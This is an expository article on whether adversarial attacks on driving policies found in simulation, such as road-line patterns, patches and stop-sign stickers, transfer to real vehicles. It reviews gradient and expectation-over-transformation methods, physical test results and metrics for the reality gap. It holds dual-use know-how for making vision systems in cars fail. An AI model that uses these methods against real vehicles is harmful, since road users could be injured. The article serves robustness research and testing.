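# Do adversarial attacks on driving policies found in simulation work on real vehicles?

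## How driving systems are attacked and tested in simulation

An adversarial attack on a driving system changes the system's input or surroundings in a way chosen by search to make the system fail. The change can be a marking on the road, an altered sign, an object by the kerb or a manoeuvre by another car. Researchers can run the search in a driving simulator, where a crash does no physical harm. It is much less clear whether the changes found in simulation also make real vehicles fail.

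*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) describes such a search in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. Two neural networks separately drove a simulated car, converting images from its camera into steering, acceleration and braking. The researchers laid a square canvas across the simulated road and drew one or two plain black lines on it, which most human drivers would take for tyre marks. They varied the lines' positions, angles and spacing, and sent the car over each version. At a right-hand bend, some of the patterns made the car steer left, out of its lane and into a collision.

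Suppose a test engineer prints the worst of these patterns, lays it on a closed track and drives a real car over it. The lines are easy to copy, but the camera, daylight, tyres and probably the driving software will differ from the simulated ones. The real car may not leave its lane as the simulated car did, and if it does, the pattern may not be the cause.

### Adversarial examples and how a gradient finds them

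The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input that is similar to an original one, by some measure of distance, but changes a model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The black lines fit this definition only loosely, because they visibly change the road, although the correct way to drive stays the same.

The usual way to find such an input starts from the structure of the network. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and simple functions, with coefficients (the weights) that come out of training. Calculus gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates is the gradient. Developers use a gradient with respect to the weights to reduce a network's errors during training; an attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient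 with respect to the pixels to increase them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the weights, J the training loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) and ε the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. The attack changes each pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the network outputs a steering angle, the attacker can replace J with that angle and increase it to steer the car right or decrease it to steer left.

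Changes too small to notice can alter a network's output because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by εmn. A one-megapixel colour image holds three million values. If each changes by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, the sum shifts by about 11,800 times as much as it would if one input of average weight moved across its full range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so a trial of an optimised pattern needs a comparison run with a random one. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the attack to work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural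 Networks* (2016) describes a stronger version that takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and keeps the total change within ε.

Researchers cannot alter every pixel that a car's camera records, so for physical attacks they often use an adversarial patch. This is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one area of the scene, whose colours they have optimised to mislead a model. The colours don't have to stay close to those of the original scene, so the patch can alter its small area strongly.

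Computing this gradient requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. A black-box attacker can observe only the model's outputs or the vehicle's behaviour. Boloor and colleagues used a black-box attack, trying patterns and recording what the car did, because following a gradient over the whole image produces changes that no one can paint. NIST defines white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls everything between that and black-box "gray-box". The distinction matters for vehicles because an attacker can have white-box access to one network but only partial knowledge of the system that moves the car. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes such an attacker, who has downloaded the weights of the car's image network but has no access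 to its controllers, rules or other sensors.

### From classifier to driving agent

Much of the evidence on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", and an attack on it succeeds when the label changes. An object detector finds every object of interest in the picture and returns a class and a rectangle, called a bounding box, for each. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bounding box gives an object's approximate location but not its shape. An attacker can try to make the detector miss a real object or report one that isn't there.

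The driving policy is the learned part of a driving system that turns sensor input into steering and speed, or into a path to follow. In older designs, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate modules, with the detector near the start of the sequence. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use "end-to-end" for systems in which training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or plan, even if recognisable stages remain inside. A policy usually outputs a quantity rather than a label, so an attack makes the car steer a little more or less than it should, and whether that amounts to a failure depends on the road.

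The driving agent consists of the policy and the controllers, rules and other sensors that determine what the vehicle does. The easiest way to tell these parts apart is to follow one camera frame through an agent like those research teams have submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition.

As the car approaches the right-hand bend, its camera captures an image. The agent also has a GPS position and the next target point on its route, or a command such as "turn right", because the image alone doesn't show which way the car needs to go at a junction. The model uses these inputs to predict waypoints, a short list of positions ahead of the car, in coordinates that put the car at (0, 0). The direction of the waypoints encodes steering and their spacing encodes speed.

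A controller then turns the waypoints into commands. It picks an aim point on the predicted path and measures the angle e between the car's heading and that point. In the default controller of Bench2Drive, a set of test routes built on CARLA, the aim point lies about four metres ahead, according to Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*. Most agents of this type use a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which in outline computes

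steering = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of recent values of e) + K₃ · (change in e since the last frame)

Engineers tune the three constants by hand. The first term steers towards the aim point, the second corrects an error that persists, and the third reacts to how fast the error is changing, so the command depends on earlier frames as well as the current one.

Some agents apply a rule that can override the waypoints before a command is sent. Wong and colleagues describe two, NEAT and TCP, that steer toward the next GPS target instead if the waypoints' direction deviates too far from it. Bench2Drive's default controller does something similar when the angle to the target is smaller than the angle to the waypoints, or when the tracking error is large. With a rule like the one in NEAT and TCP, a pattern that shifts the waypoints far to the left may cause the agent to ignore them, while a smaller shift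 still affects the steering. The two networks at the start of this section produced steering commands directly, without waypoints.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers can test the black lines on the bend in two ways. In an open-loop test, they record one drive without the lines, paste the lines into every recorded frame, feed the frames to the network and measure how far the steering output moves. The inputs are fixed in advance, so if the network outputs hard left at frame 20, frame 21 still shows the road from the middle of the correct lane.

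In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the policy's output, which changes what the camera sees next. If the car moves left, the next frame shows the road from further left. This feedback can help or hinder an attack. A policy trained on recordings of good driving has seen few examples of a car out of position, so once the car drifts, the policy may make larger errors that take it further off course. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) uses the term "snowball effect" for small deviations that are harmless in a short open-loop test but grow into failures over a long drive. But each frame also gives the policy a chance to steer back, and an adversarial pattern can no longer interfere once it is out of view.

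A single misread frame seldom matters much, because a car moving at 20 km/h with a camera taking ten frames a second travels only about 56 centimetres between frames. A marking that comes into view ten metres ahead appears in about eighteen frames before the car reaches it, and it has to push the steering the same way in most of them to run the car off the road. Boloor and colleagues therefore used the sum of the steering angles over all the frames that contained the marking as their objective.

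Some tests, such as NAVSIM, lie in between. This benchmark, made from recordings of real traffic, simulates four seconds of driving along the path a model plans from one moment. Its second version adds starting views near the human driver's path. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the benchmark renders these views in advance, so the model never receives a view that its own plan produced.

### Why researchers simulate

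A closed-loop test needs a world that responds to the car. The real world is a poor place to look for failures because they are rare there and dangerous to provoke. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), it takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to human drivers', and a change to the software can call for new evidence. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, gives the example of a child running into the road, which no one can responsibly stage with a real child.

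Tests are also harder to repeat on a real track than in simulation. Boloor and colleagues compared 375 versions of the double line on the right-hand bend alone, and could run sixteen copies of the simulator at once. A track crew would have had to lay down and clean off each version, then wait for the same weather.

### What a simulator computes, and where it departs from reality

CARLA advances in short time steps. At each step, it takes the agent's steering, throttle and brake commands, moves the car and other road users, simulates what the car's sensors would record from the new position, and sends that data to the agent. Each part of this calculation is a model with its own errors.

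A CARLA scene consists of three-dimensional objects that artists made by hand, and the user chooses the settings for the sun and sky. The first version offered eighteen combinations of light and weather. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the geometry simple so that images would render quickly. Colour is a particular problem for patches. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight washed out their patches, so they eventually turned off the lighting on the patch to keep its colours the same in any sunlight, which is impossible with a printed patch.

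The simulated camera first renders a clean image. According to CARLA's *Cameras and sensors*, the simulator can then add grain, glare around bright lights, automatic exposure and lens flare to this image. These effects imitate the look of a photograph but don't reproduce the lens, sensor chip and processing of any particular camera. CARLA also has pseudo-sensors, which no real car has, that give the exact depth and object class of every pixel.

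CARLA's original version used the physics engine PhysX to simulate vehicle motion. According to NVIDIA, which makes PhysX, the engine computes the force in each suspension spring and uses it to find the load on each tyre. It then computes a force at the road surface from the load, steering angle, friction and wheel speed, adds up the forces and moves the car body. Users can set the tyre friction and maximum steering angle, as CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* explains, but these values match a particular car only if somebody has measured that car. According to a comment in CARLA's source code, Unreal Engine 5, the game engine under its newer version, squares the steering input by default, so a command of 0.1 turns the wheels by about 1% of full lock. CARLA's developers override this default with a linear response, which gives 10%. An attack that induced a command of 0.1 would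 therefore turn the wheels ten times as far with the linear response as with the default.

Other road users follow scripts. In the version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, cars keep to their lanes and obey the lights, and pedestrians wander about town on routes that favour pavements and crossings. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian disappears and a new one appears elsewhere. This scripting matters a great deal if the attack is another driver's manoeuvre, but not if it is a pattern painted on an empty bend.

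The policy may also have been trained in the simulator. *LaWanle* argues that CARLA's game-engine images and small set of scripted scenes let a policy overfit, learning the peculiarities of the simulator along with driving. An attack on such a policy may exploit a weakness that a policy trained on real roads does not have.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. They say it can lead to false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not recur in reality, and to false confidence, which arises when the simulator is less demanding than the road. They also point out that a test can combine simulated and real elements, as when a physical car on an empty track reacts to virtual traffic.

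### Digital twins and neural rendering

CARLA's first towns were invented, so a test on one of their roads cannot be repeated on the same road in the real world. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular vehicle or place, built from measurements of it. For example, *DriveE2E* (2025) presents a benchmark that places copies of real intersections in CARLA and fills them with traffic reconstructed from roadside sensor data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's proving ground for automated vehicles, is building a twin of its physical test track, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Omniverse NuRec Reaches General Availability*.

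Mcity's twin uses neural rendering, which replaces the artists' models with a scene learned from photographs taken while driving through it. A computer adjusts a three-dimensional representation of the scene until its images match the photographs taken from the same positions. It can then produce images from positions where there was no camera, so the simulated car can leave the recorded path, as a closed-loop test requires. CARLA's *AI Rendering* describes one such tool, NVIDIA's NuRec, as part of the simulator, and developers can use it to add objects to the rebuilt scene. However, the photographs constrain the images less as the car moves further from the recorded path, and a steering attack tries to make it leave that path. The photographs also don't show how the car's steering responds or how well its tyres grip the road, so someone still has to measure these separately.

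## What counts as transfer

Asking whether an attack "transfers" from simulation to a real vehicle can mean several things, and an experiment that settles one of them can leave the others open. The word also has a separate use in robotics. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "sim2real" for training a driving system in simulation and then running it on a real vehicle, which succeeds when the real car drives well. An attack, by contrast, transfers when the real car fails as the simulated one did.

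### Five meanings of the word

| Name | The attack works on | The question is whether it also works on |
|---|---|---|
| Model transfer | the model used to compute it | a different model |
| Print transfer | a digital image | a printed or displayed object in front of a camera |
| Scene transfer | a simulated scene | the matching real scene |
| Behaviour transfer | the model's output | the movement of the vehicle |
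| Site transfer | one vehicle or place | another vehicle or place |

Boloor and colleagues' black lines changed a simulated car's steering commands and made it crash, which counts as behaviour transfer, but only in simulation. Because the whole experiment was simulated, it could not test print or scene transfer.

Print transfer can also occur without behaviour transfer. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that alter a stop sign so that an object detector misses it. They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them outdoors with a phone, from 45 metres down to 4 metres, as an approaching car would see them. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the YOLO v2 detector.

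The researchers then used these results in a driving simulator. The simulator supplied the true position of the stop sign, and they randomly deleted it as often as the real detector had missed the printed sign at the same distance. Standard tracking, planning and control software drove the simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. The car never crossed the stop line under any of the five attacks they tried.

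The attacks hid the sign mainly when the car was still too far away to need to brake. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack on another detector, YOLO v3, hid the sign in about 62% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in fewer than 10% at 15 to 20 metres. The tracker, which keeps a record of each object from frame to frame, had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking, the violation rate rose by around 70%. Their zero result is also specific to their set-up. Random deletion spreads the missed frames fairly evenly, while a real detector may miss a sign in many frames in a row, which would make it harder for a tracker to keep its record of the sign.

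The same experiments include a failure of model transfer. One of the printed signs targeted Faster R-CNN, another common detector, and the sign's designers had used the same image in their own physical tests. On Wang and colleagues' copy of Faster R-CNN, it succeeded only 5.2% of the time, and only beyond 40 metres. They suggest that the attack transfers poorly between their copy and the one the designers used, which had the same design but may have had different weights.

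Site transfer can mean that an attack method works at a second site or, more strongly, that the same sign works at both. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack on YOLO v2 from its published description and tested it outdoors at up to 30 feet. It succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with about 63.5% in the original work. This is good evidence that the method works in a second place with a second camera, but it doesn't show that one particular sign would work in both places, because the researchers had to compute a new one.

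In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) deliberately moved a small car to a second room, where the track had lane markings 3 centimetres wide instead of 10, no centre line and a differently coloured floor. They did this to check whether their test methods still worked there, but a team could test a printed pattern the same way.

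Behaviour can transfer imperfectly even without an attack. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin in ordinary driving. The distributions of steering outputs were statistically indistinguishable, but those of cross-track error (the vehicle's sideways distance from the line it should follow) differed significantly, and the real car took a less smooth path. The researchers suggest several causes, including noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the wheels' response. An attack that shifts the steering output equally in simulation and reality may therefore still move the two cars by different amounts.

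### Reproduction rate, lift and retained effect

Three numbers describe how well a set of simulated failures carries over to a real vehicle. The simplest is the reproduction rate:

reproduction rate = real failures ÷ simulated failures tested

A car can also leave its lane for reasons unrelated to the attack, so a trial needs a random-pattern control. This is a run with an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place. The lift is the difference the optimisation makes:

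lift = real failure rate under attack − real failure rate under the random-pattern control

In an invented example, a team has 20 patterns that each ran a simulated car off the road. The team prints them and drives a real car over each one once. The car leaves the road 8 times, so the reproduction rate is 8/20, or 40%. The team then repeats the test with 20 random patterns, and the car leaves the road twice, so the control failure rate is 2/20, or 10%. The lift is the difference between the two rates, 30 percentage points. With so few runs, these figures have wide margins of error.

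If the car had failed on 7 of the 20 random patterns, the reproduction rate would still be 40%, but the lift would drop to 5 points. The most likely explanation would then be that this car has trouble with any large pattern on the road. That would be worth knowing, but it would not show that the search in simulation had found unusually effective patterns.

Wang and colleagues' measurements show how much a comparison run can matter. Their 71.2% is the average miss rate across nine distance bands. The same average for an unaltered sign is about 66%, mainly because YOLO v2 never detected it beyond 20 metres. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. An unaltered sign is also a weaker control than a random pattern, because it can't show whether any sticker of that size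 would have had the same effect.

Reproduction rate and lift both depend on a yes-or-no verdict. The retained effect uses the size of the deviation instead:

retained effect = extra deviation in reality ÷ extra deviation in simulation

In both simulation and reality, the extra deviation is the deviation under attack minus the deviation under the control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the simulated car strays at most 0.1 metres from its line with a random pattern and 0.9 metres with the attack. The real car strays 0.3 metres with a random pattern and 0.7 metres with the attack. The extra deviation is 0.8 metres in simulation and 0.4 metres in reality, so the retained effect is 50%.

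If the car leaves its lane at 0.8 metres, this attack fails to reproduce, although half of its effect remains. A real car that had already drifted 0.5 metres in the control run would reach 0.9 metres with the same extra 0.4, and the failure would count as reproduced. Whether a failure reproduces therefore depends partly on how much room the car has left in its lane, while the retained effect depends on this much less. A team should compare the two runs at the same point along the road, because a crash ends the run and cuts the deviation short. To compare a small car with a full-size one, the team should also express each deviation as a share of the lane width.

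The retained effect is harder to measure than a verdict because it depends on the car's position, which is known exactly in simulation but has to be measured in a real test. Stocco and colleagues had no position sensor on their car, so they trained a neural network to estimate cross-track error from its camera images. The estimates were off by an average of 2.34 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide, accurate enough to detect a large swerve but not a slight one. In the 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues used fixed infrared cameras that located reflective markers on the car 100 times a second.

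### False alarms and false confidence

A simulated test can raise a false alarm, when the car fails only in simulation, or give false confidence, when it fails only in reality. The following table shows the results of the invented trial of 20 patterns.

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 8 reproduced failures | 12 false alarms |
| Simulated car passes | false confidence: not tested | agreement: not tested |

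The team tested only patterns that had made the simulated car fail, so every attack run falls in the top row. The trial therefore gives a false-alarm rate, 12 out of 20, but no information about the bottom row. Some patterns that the search discarded as harmless may still run the real car off the road, and the team would have to print and test some of them to find out.

The control runs give limited evidence about the bottom row. Two of the 20 random patterns made the real car fail. If the simulated car drove safely over those two, they are cases of false confidence. That is a reason to run the controls in the simulator too, which takes almost no extra effort.

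Stocco and colleagues could count both kinds of error because they ran every test condition both in simulation and on a physical car, including conditions that had caused no trouble in simulation. Their tests altered the camera images, mostly with ordinary disturbances such as blur, noise and fog. They compared 86 successful simulated runs with runs on the physical car, and 25 of the physical runs (29%) failed. Replaying only the simulated failures would have missed all 25.

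Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that false confidence can leave a dangerous fault undetected, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary investigation or retesting. They also caution that a simulated failure may not recur because of chance variation between runs or because the team set up the two tests differently. So if a car drives over a pattern once without incident, the pattern is only a provisional false alarm, and repeated runs would show whether the car sometimes fails on it.

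### Hard cases

Stocco and colleagues attacked their small car by adding a computed perturbation to every camera frame before it reached the network. The camera, track and motors were real and the test was closed-loop, so it tested behaviour transfer on a physical car. It did not test print transfer, because the perturbation was never printed, lit by daylight or captured through a lens. The attack requires access to the camera frames, so someone who can only change the roadside could not carry it out.

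A digital addition can come closer to a physical object than this. In mixed-reality tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues in 2025, a system tracked the real car, and a simulator drew a virtual obstacle as the car's camera would see it from that position. Software then blended the obstacle into the real image. A virtual patch added this way would grow and change shape as the car approached, as a real one does, but it would still lack the effects of ink, reflections and changing light.

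A pattern on a monitor reaches the camera through a real lens, so it counts as print transfer in the broad sense used here. But a monitor produces its own light and can show colours that a printer cannot, while a print's appearance depends on the light that falls on it. Success with a monitor therefore supports claims about roadside screens more than claims about posters or paint. What the monitor shows also matters. If it displays only the patch and a car drives past it, the test includes a real scene and a moving vehicle. If a stationary camera faces a monitor that displays the whole simulated road, only the camera is real.

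The real car may also run a policy that its developers have retrained on real images. Stocco and colleagues trained each of three network designs twice, once on images from the simulator and once on images from the physical track. They computed each perturbation from the training images of the model under attack, which implies that the simulated and real cars had different perturbations as well as different weights. The comparison therefore shows whether the same method of attack works in both settings, but not whether a particular perturbation found in simulation works on the real car.

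An attack can fail on a retrained policy in a real trial for at least two reasons: the new weights may resist it, or the real scene may weaken it. One way to separate these is to test the original pattern on the retrained policy in the simulator, if the policy can drive there. If the pattern also fails in the simulator, the problem is model transfer, and the real trial provides little evidence about scene transfer.

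Using the same policy in simulation and on the real car avoids this difficulty, but a policy trained only on simulated images may drive a real car badly even without an attack. Either way, the team first needs to show that the policy drives normally. Before testing any disturbance, Stocco and colleagues had each of their six models complete 50 consecutive laps without leaving the track. The retrained case is messy but probably the realistic one, since an outsider who searches for attacks in a simulator will seldom have the policy that the target car runs.

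The most awkward case is a failure that recurs for a different reason. Suppose a simulated car swerves left because its network mistakes two black lines for the edge of the lane. The real car also swerves left on the track, but the cause is low sun reflecting into its camera from the glossy canvas on which the lines are printed. This counts as a success in the reproduction rate. A random pattern on the same canvas would probably cause the same swerve, so the lift would correctly stay near zero.

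Lift does not exclude every such coincidence. An optimised pattern might be darker than the random ones and make the real car brake hard because a second detector, absent from the simulated agent, reports an obstacle. The lift would include this failure because the pattern caused it, even though the simulation had not predicted it. A team can look for these cases by recording the steering output in simulation and on the real car, then checking whether it departs from the control run at the same place and in the same direction.

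It can also replace the simulated parts of the test one at a time. The 2025 experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues compared four set-ups:

- a fully simulated test
- a real car that drives on simulated images
- a real car that drives on real images with virtual objects added
- a fully real test

If an attack works on the real car with simulated images but fails with real ones, the cause is what the camera delivers, not how the car responds to commands. The researchers found that critical failures often took different forms in different set-ups, and that differences in sensing contributed more to the changes in behaviour than differences in the car's response did. Getting the same result in two set-ups is therefore fairly weak evidence that it has the same cause in both.

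### What studies of the reality gap measure

Few studies report the outcomes needed to calculate these rates. For a 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 4,195 publications in a database of peer-reviewed research and kept 235 that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in driving tests. Of these, 76% propose a way to reduce it, and 132 (56%) compare simulation with reality directly or through matched cases.

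The mapping sorts measurements into families, including sensing and perception, driving-system behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two of these four families, and three report all four. Calculating a reproduction rate requires a safety outcome, such as a collision, near miss or pass-or-fail verdict, and 34 studies report one. The mapping covers the reality gap in general and doesn't count attack studies separately, so the number of studies with usable results on attacks could be much smaller.

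Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that real content does not prove that simulated and real tests would give the same result. They found 55 studies whose point of comparison was real in every respect they classified, from the road to the vehicle's controls. Five of those used recordings instead of a physical experiment, so they could compare images but not closed-loop driving.

They argue that a difference between simulation and reality matters to a test only if it changes how the car behaves and that change alters the verdict. Each step needs its own evidence. More realistic images may not change the driving at all, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is braking at the last possible moment. The mapping could not establish how many of the 235 studies had demonstrated both steps.

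They propose that researchers run matched simulated and physical tests, publish all four cells of the pass-or-fail table, and report routine cases separately from those close to the limit. Separate reporting is especially relevant to attacks, because a search that stops as soon as the simulated car crosses the lane boundary will find patterns that barely cause a failure. A slight difference in grip or lighting could reverse the result on a real road.

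## Physical attacks on image classifiers and sign recognition

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether a pattern that fools a network in one photograph of a road sign still fools it as a car drives towards the sign. The dispute is relevant because people who doubt that attacks found in simulation would work on a driving policy often contrast them with printed patterns, which they say do fool real image classifiers.

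### The case against adversarial signs

In earlier experiments, researchers printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone, and a classifier still misread many of them. But they took the photographs from close range. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai et al., 2017) argued that a moving camera defeats such patterns, because each one works only over a small range of distances.

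They cropped 100 photographs of stop signs and altered each in three ways to hide it from the YOLO detector. Then they printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small signs corresponds to a few metres from a real one. The detector found the following shares of the printed signs:

| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
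| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step gradient attack | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack (searches for a small change) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at half a metre. None had any effect at 1.5 metres, but the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left to prevent.

Lu and colleagues also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

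Their experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. They optimised each pattern for a single image, so the patterns unsurprisingly stopped working when the view changed. They ask whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints, and two other papers from the same month describe ways to do it.

### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation. It includes the changes that a pattern will undergo in the real world in the search for the pattern:

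1. Draw a random set of conditions, such as the object's rotation, its distance from the camera, the lighting, the background, the printer's colour error and the camera's noise.
2. Compute the image that the camera would record under each set of conditions.
3. Run the classifier on these images and average the log-probability it gives to the wrong label that the attacker wants.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the pattern's colours, and change the colours slightly in the direction that raises it.
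5. Draw new conditions and repeat.

In symbols, the method looks for the pattern x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the object's original colouring, t is one set of conditions drawn from the range T, t(x′) is the resulting image, y_t is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over all draws. The second part keeps the altered object looking like the original. It measures the difference between the two images in LAB, a colour scale on which distance roughly matches the difference people perceive, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

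The logarithm makes the search favour patterns that work moderately well everywhere. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from nearby and 1% from far away, while another gives it 60% at both distances. The average log-probabilities are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the search ranks the second pattern much higher, although its average probability is only ten percentage points higher.

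Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball. They optimised the objects' colours to make a standard image classifier label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. The simulated conditions included any rotation, brightness from half to double the normal level, and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel. They then took 100 photographs of each object from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of them and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

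This pattern was computed entirely from simulated images and works on a real object. The simulation was crude, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, but it covered a range of lighting and colour errors wide enough to include the real ones. But the farthest simulated camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest, while a car that first sees a sign at 40 metres and passes it at 5 covers an eightfold range. The paper's method is not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range, and widening that range generally requires a more visible pattern.

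### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a similar average but took part of it over real photographs. They photographed signs at different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial crops and brightness changes. They then looked for the change of colour δ that minimises

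λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_{xᵢ} [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

The first part keeps the change small, and the mask M confines it to the places where the stickers will go. The last part is the average loss over the photographs. For each photograph xᵢ, the function Tᵢ tilts and scales the stickers to match the view, and J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from y*, the label the attacker wants.

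The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the pattern. A colour adds nothing if it matches a printable one and a lot if it is far from all of them. Without this term, the search could rely on a shade that the printer would replace with another.

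The group's later attack on detectors replaces the first part of the formula with a smoothness term, which penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. The search therefore favours large blotches over fine speckle, which a camera can't resolve from far away. One result from Lu and colleagues' prints also suggests that coarse patterns can still work from farther away. They tested the detector on some coarser patterns they had made to attack a sign classifier. With one of these attacks, the detector found 47% of the signs at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs. The comparison used only 30 signs.

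Eykholt and colleagues tested their signs on two classifiers that they had trained themselves, LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN mostly on German ones. All the attacks were white-box. The stationary tests used 15 camera positions from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away, at angles of up to 60 degrees, though the steeper angles only from close by. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame. The results show how often the classifier read a stop sign as the chosen speed limit:

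| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster, subtly altered | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 67% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier read a clean sign correctly under the same conditions, so distance and angle alone can't explain the results. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet, so the pattern worked better from farther away. These patterns still fooled the classifier when the camera was moving, and a majority vote over the frames would have given the wrong label.

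### From classifiers to detectors

The drive-by results depended on researchers cropping each frame to the sign by hand before classifying it, which no car could rely on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that cropping and resizing every frame removes most of the change in scale and angle that a moving camera introduces. A detector has to find the sign and rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which might make them easier to fool.

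The sceptics ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. They took this as evidence that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, but the stickers had been optimised for the classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, not for either detector. The attack may therefore have failed because it did not transfer between models, so the result is weak evidence about what an attacker who targeted a detector could do.

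To test the objection about cropping, Eykholt and colleagues replaced the careful crops with partly random ones that still contained most of the sign. This weakened the attack, but it still usually worked. With the black and white stickers, LISA-CNN output the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%.

Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, soon made signs that fooled a detector. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and optimised patterns to lower Faster R-CNN's average confidence across frames from 12 of the videos. When they pasted the patterns into the videos, all three versions reliably hid the sign from the detector. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past with a camera.

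Only the most extreme of the three patterns clearly worked when printed. Faster R-CNN missed it in 63% of frames, compared with 26% for an ordinary stop sign nearby. Of the other two patterns, one was missed about 7 percentage points less often than the ordinary signs and the other about 6 points more often. The ordinary signs were smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, so the comparison probably understates the attacks' effect. Even the extreme pattern's success depended on the background. At close range, the detector found it in 48 of 51 frames against the sky but missed a bright version in all seven frames against trees.

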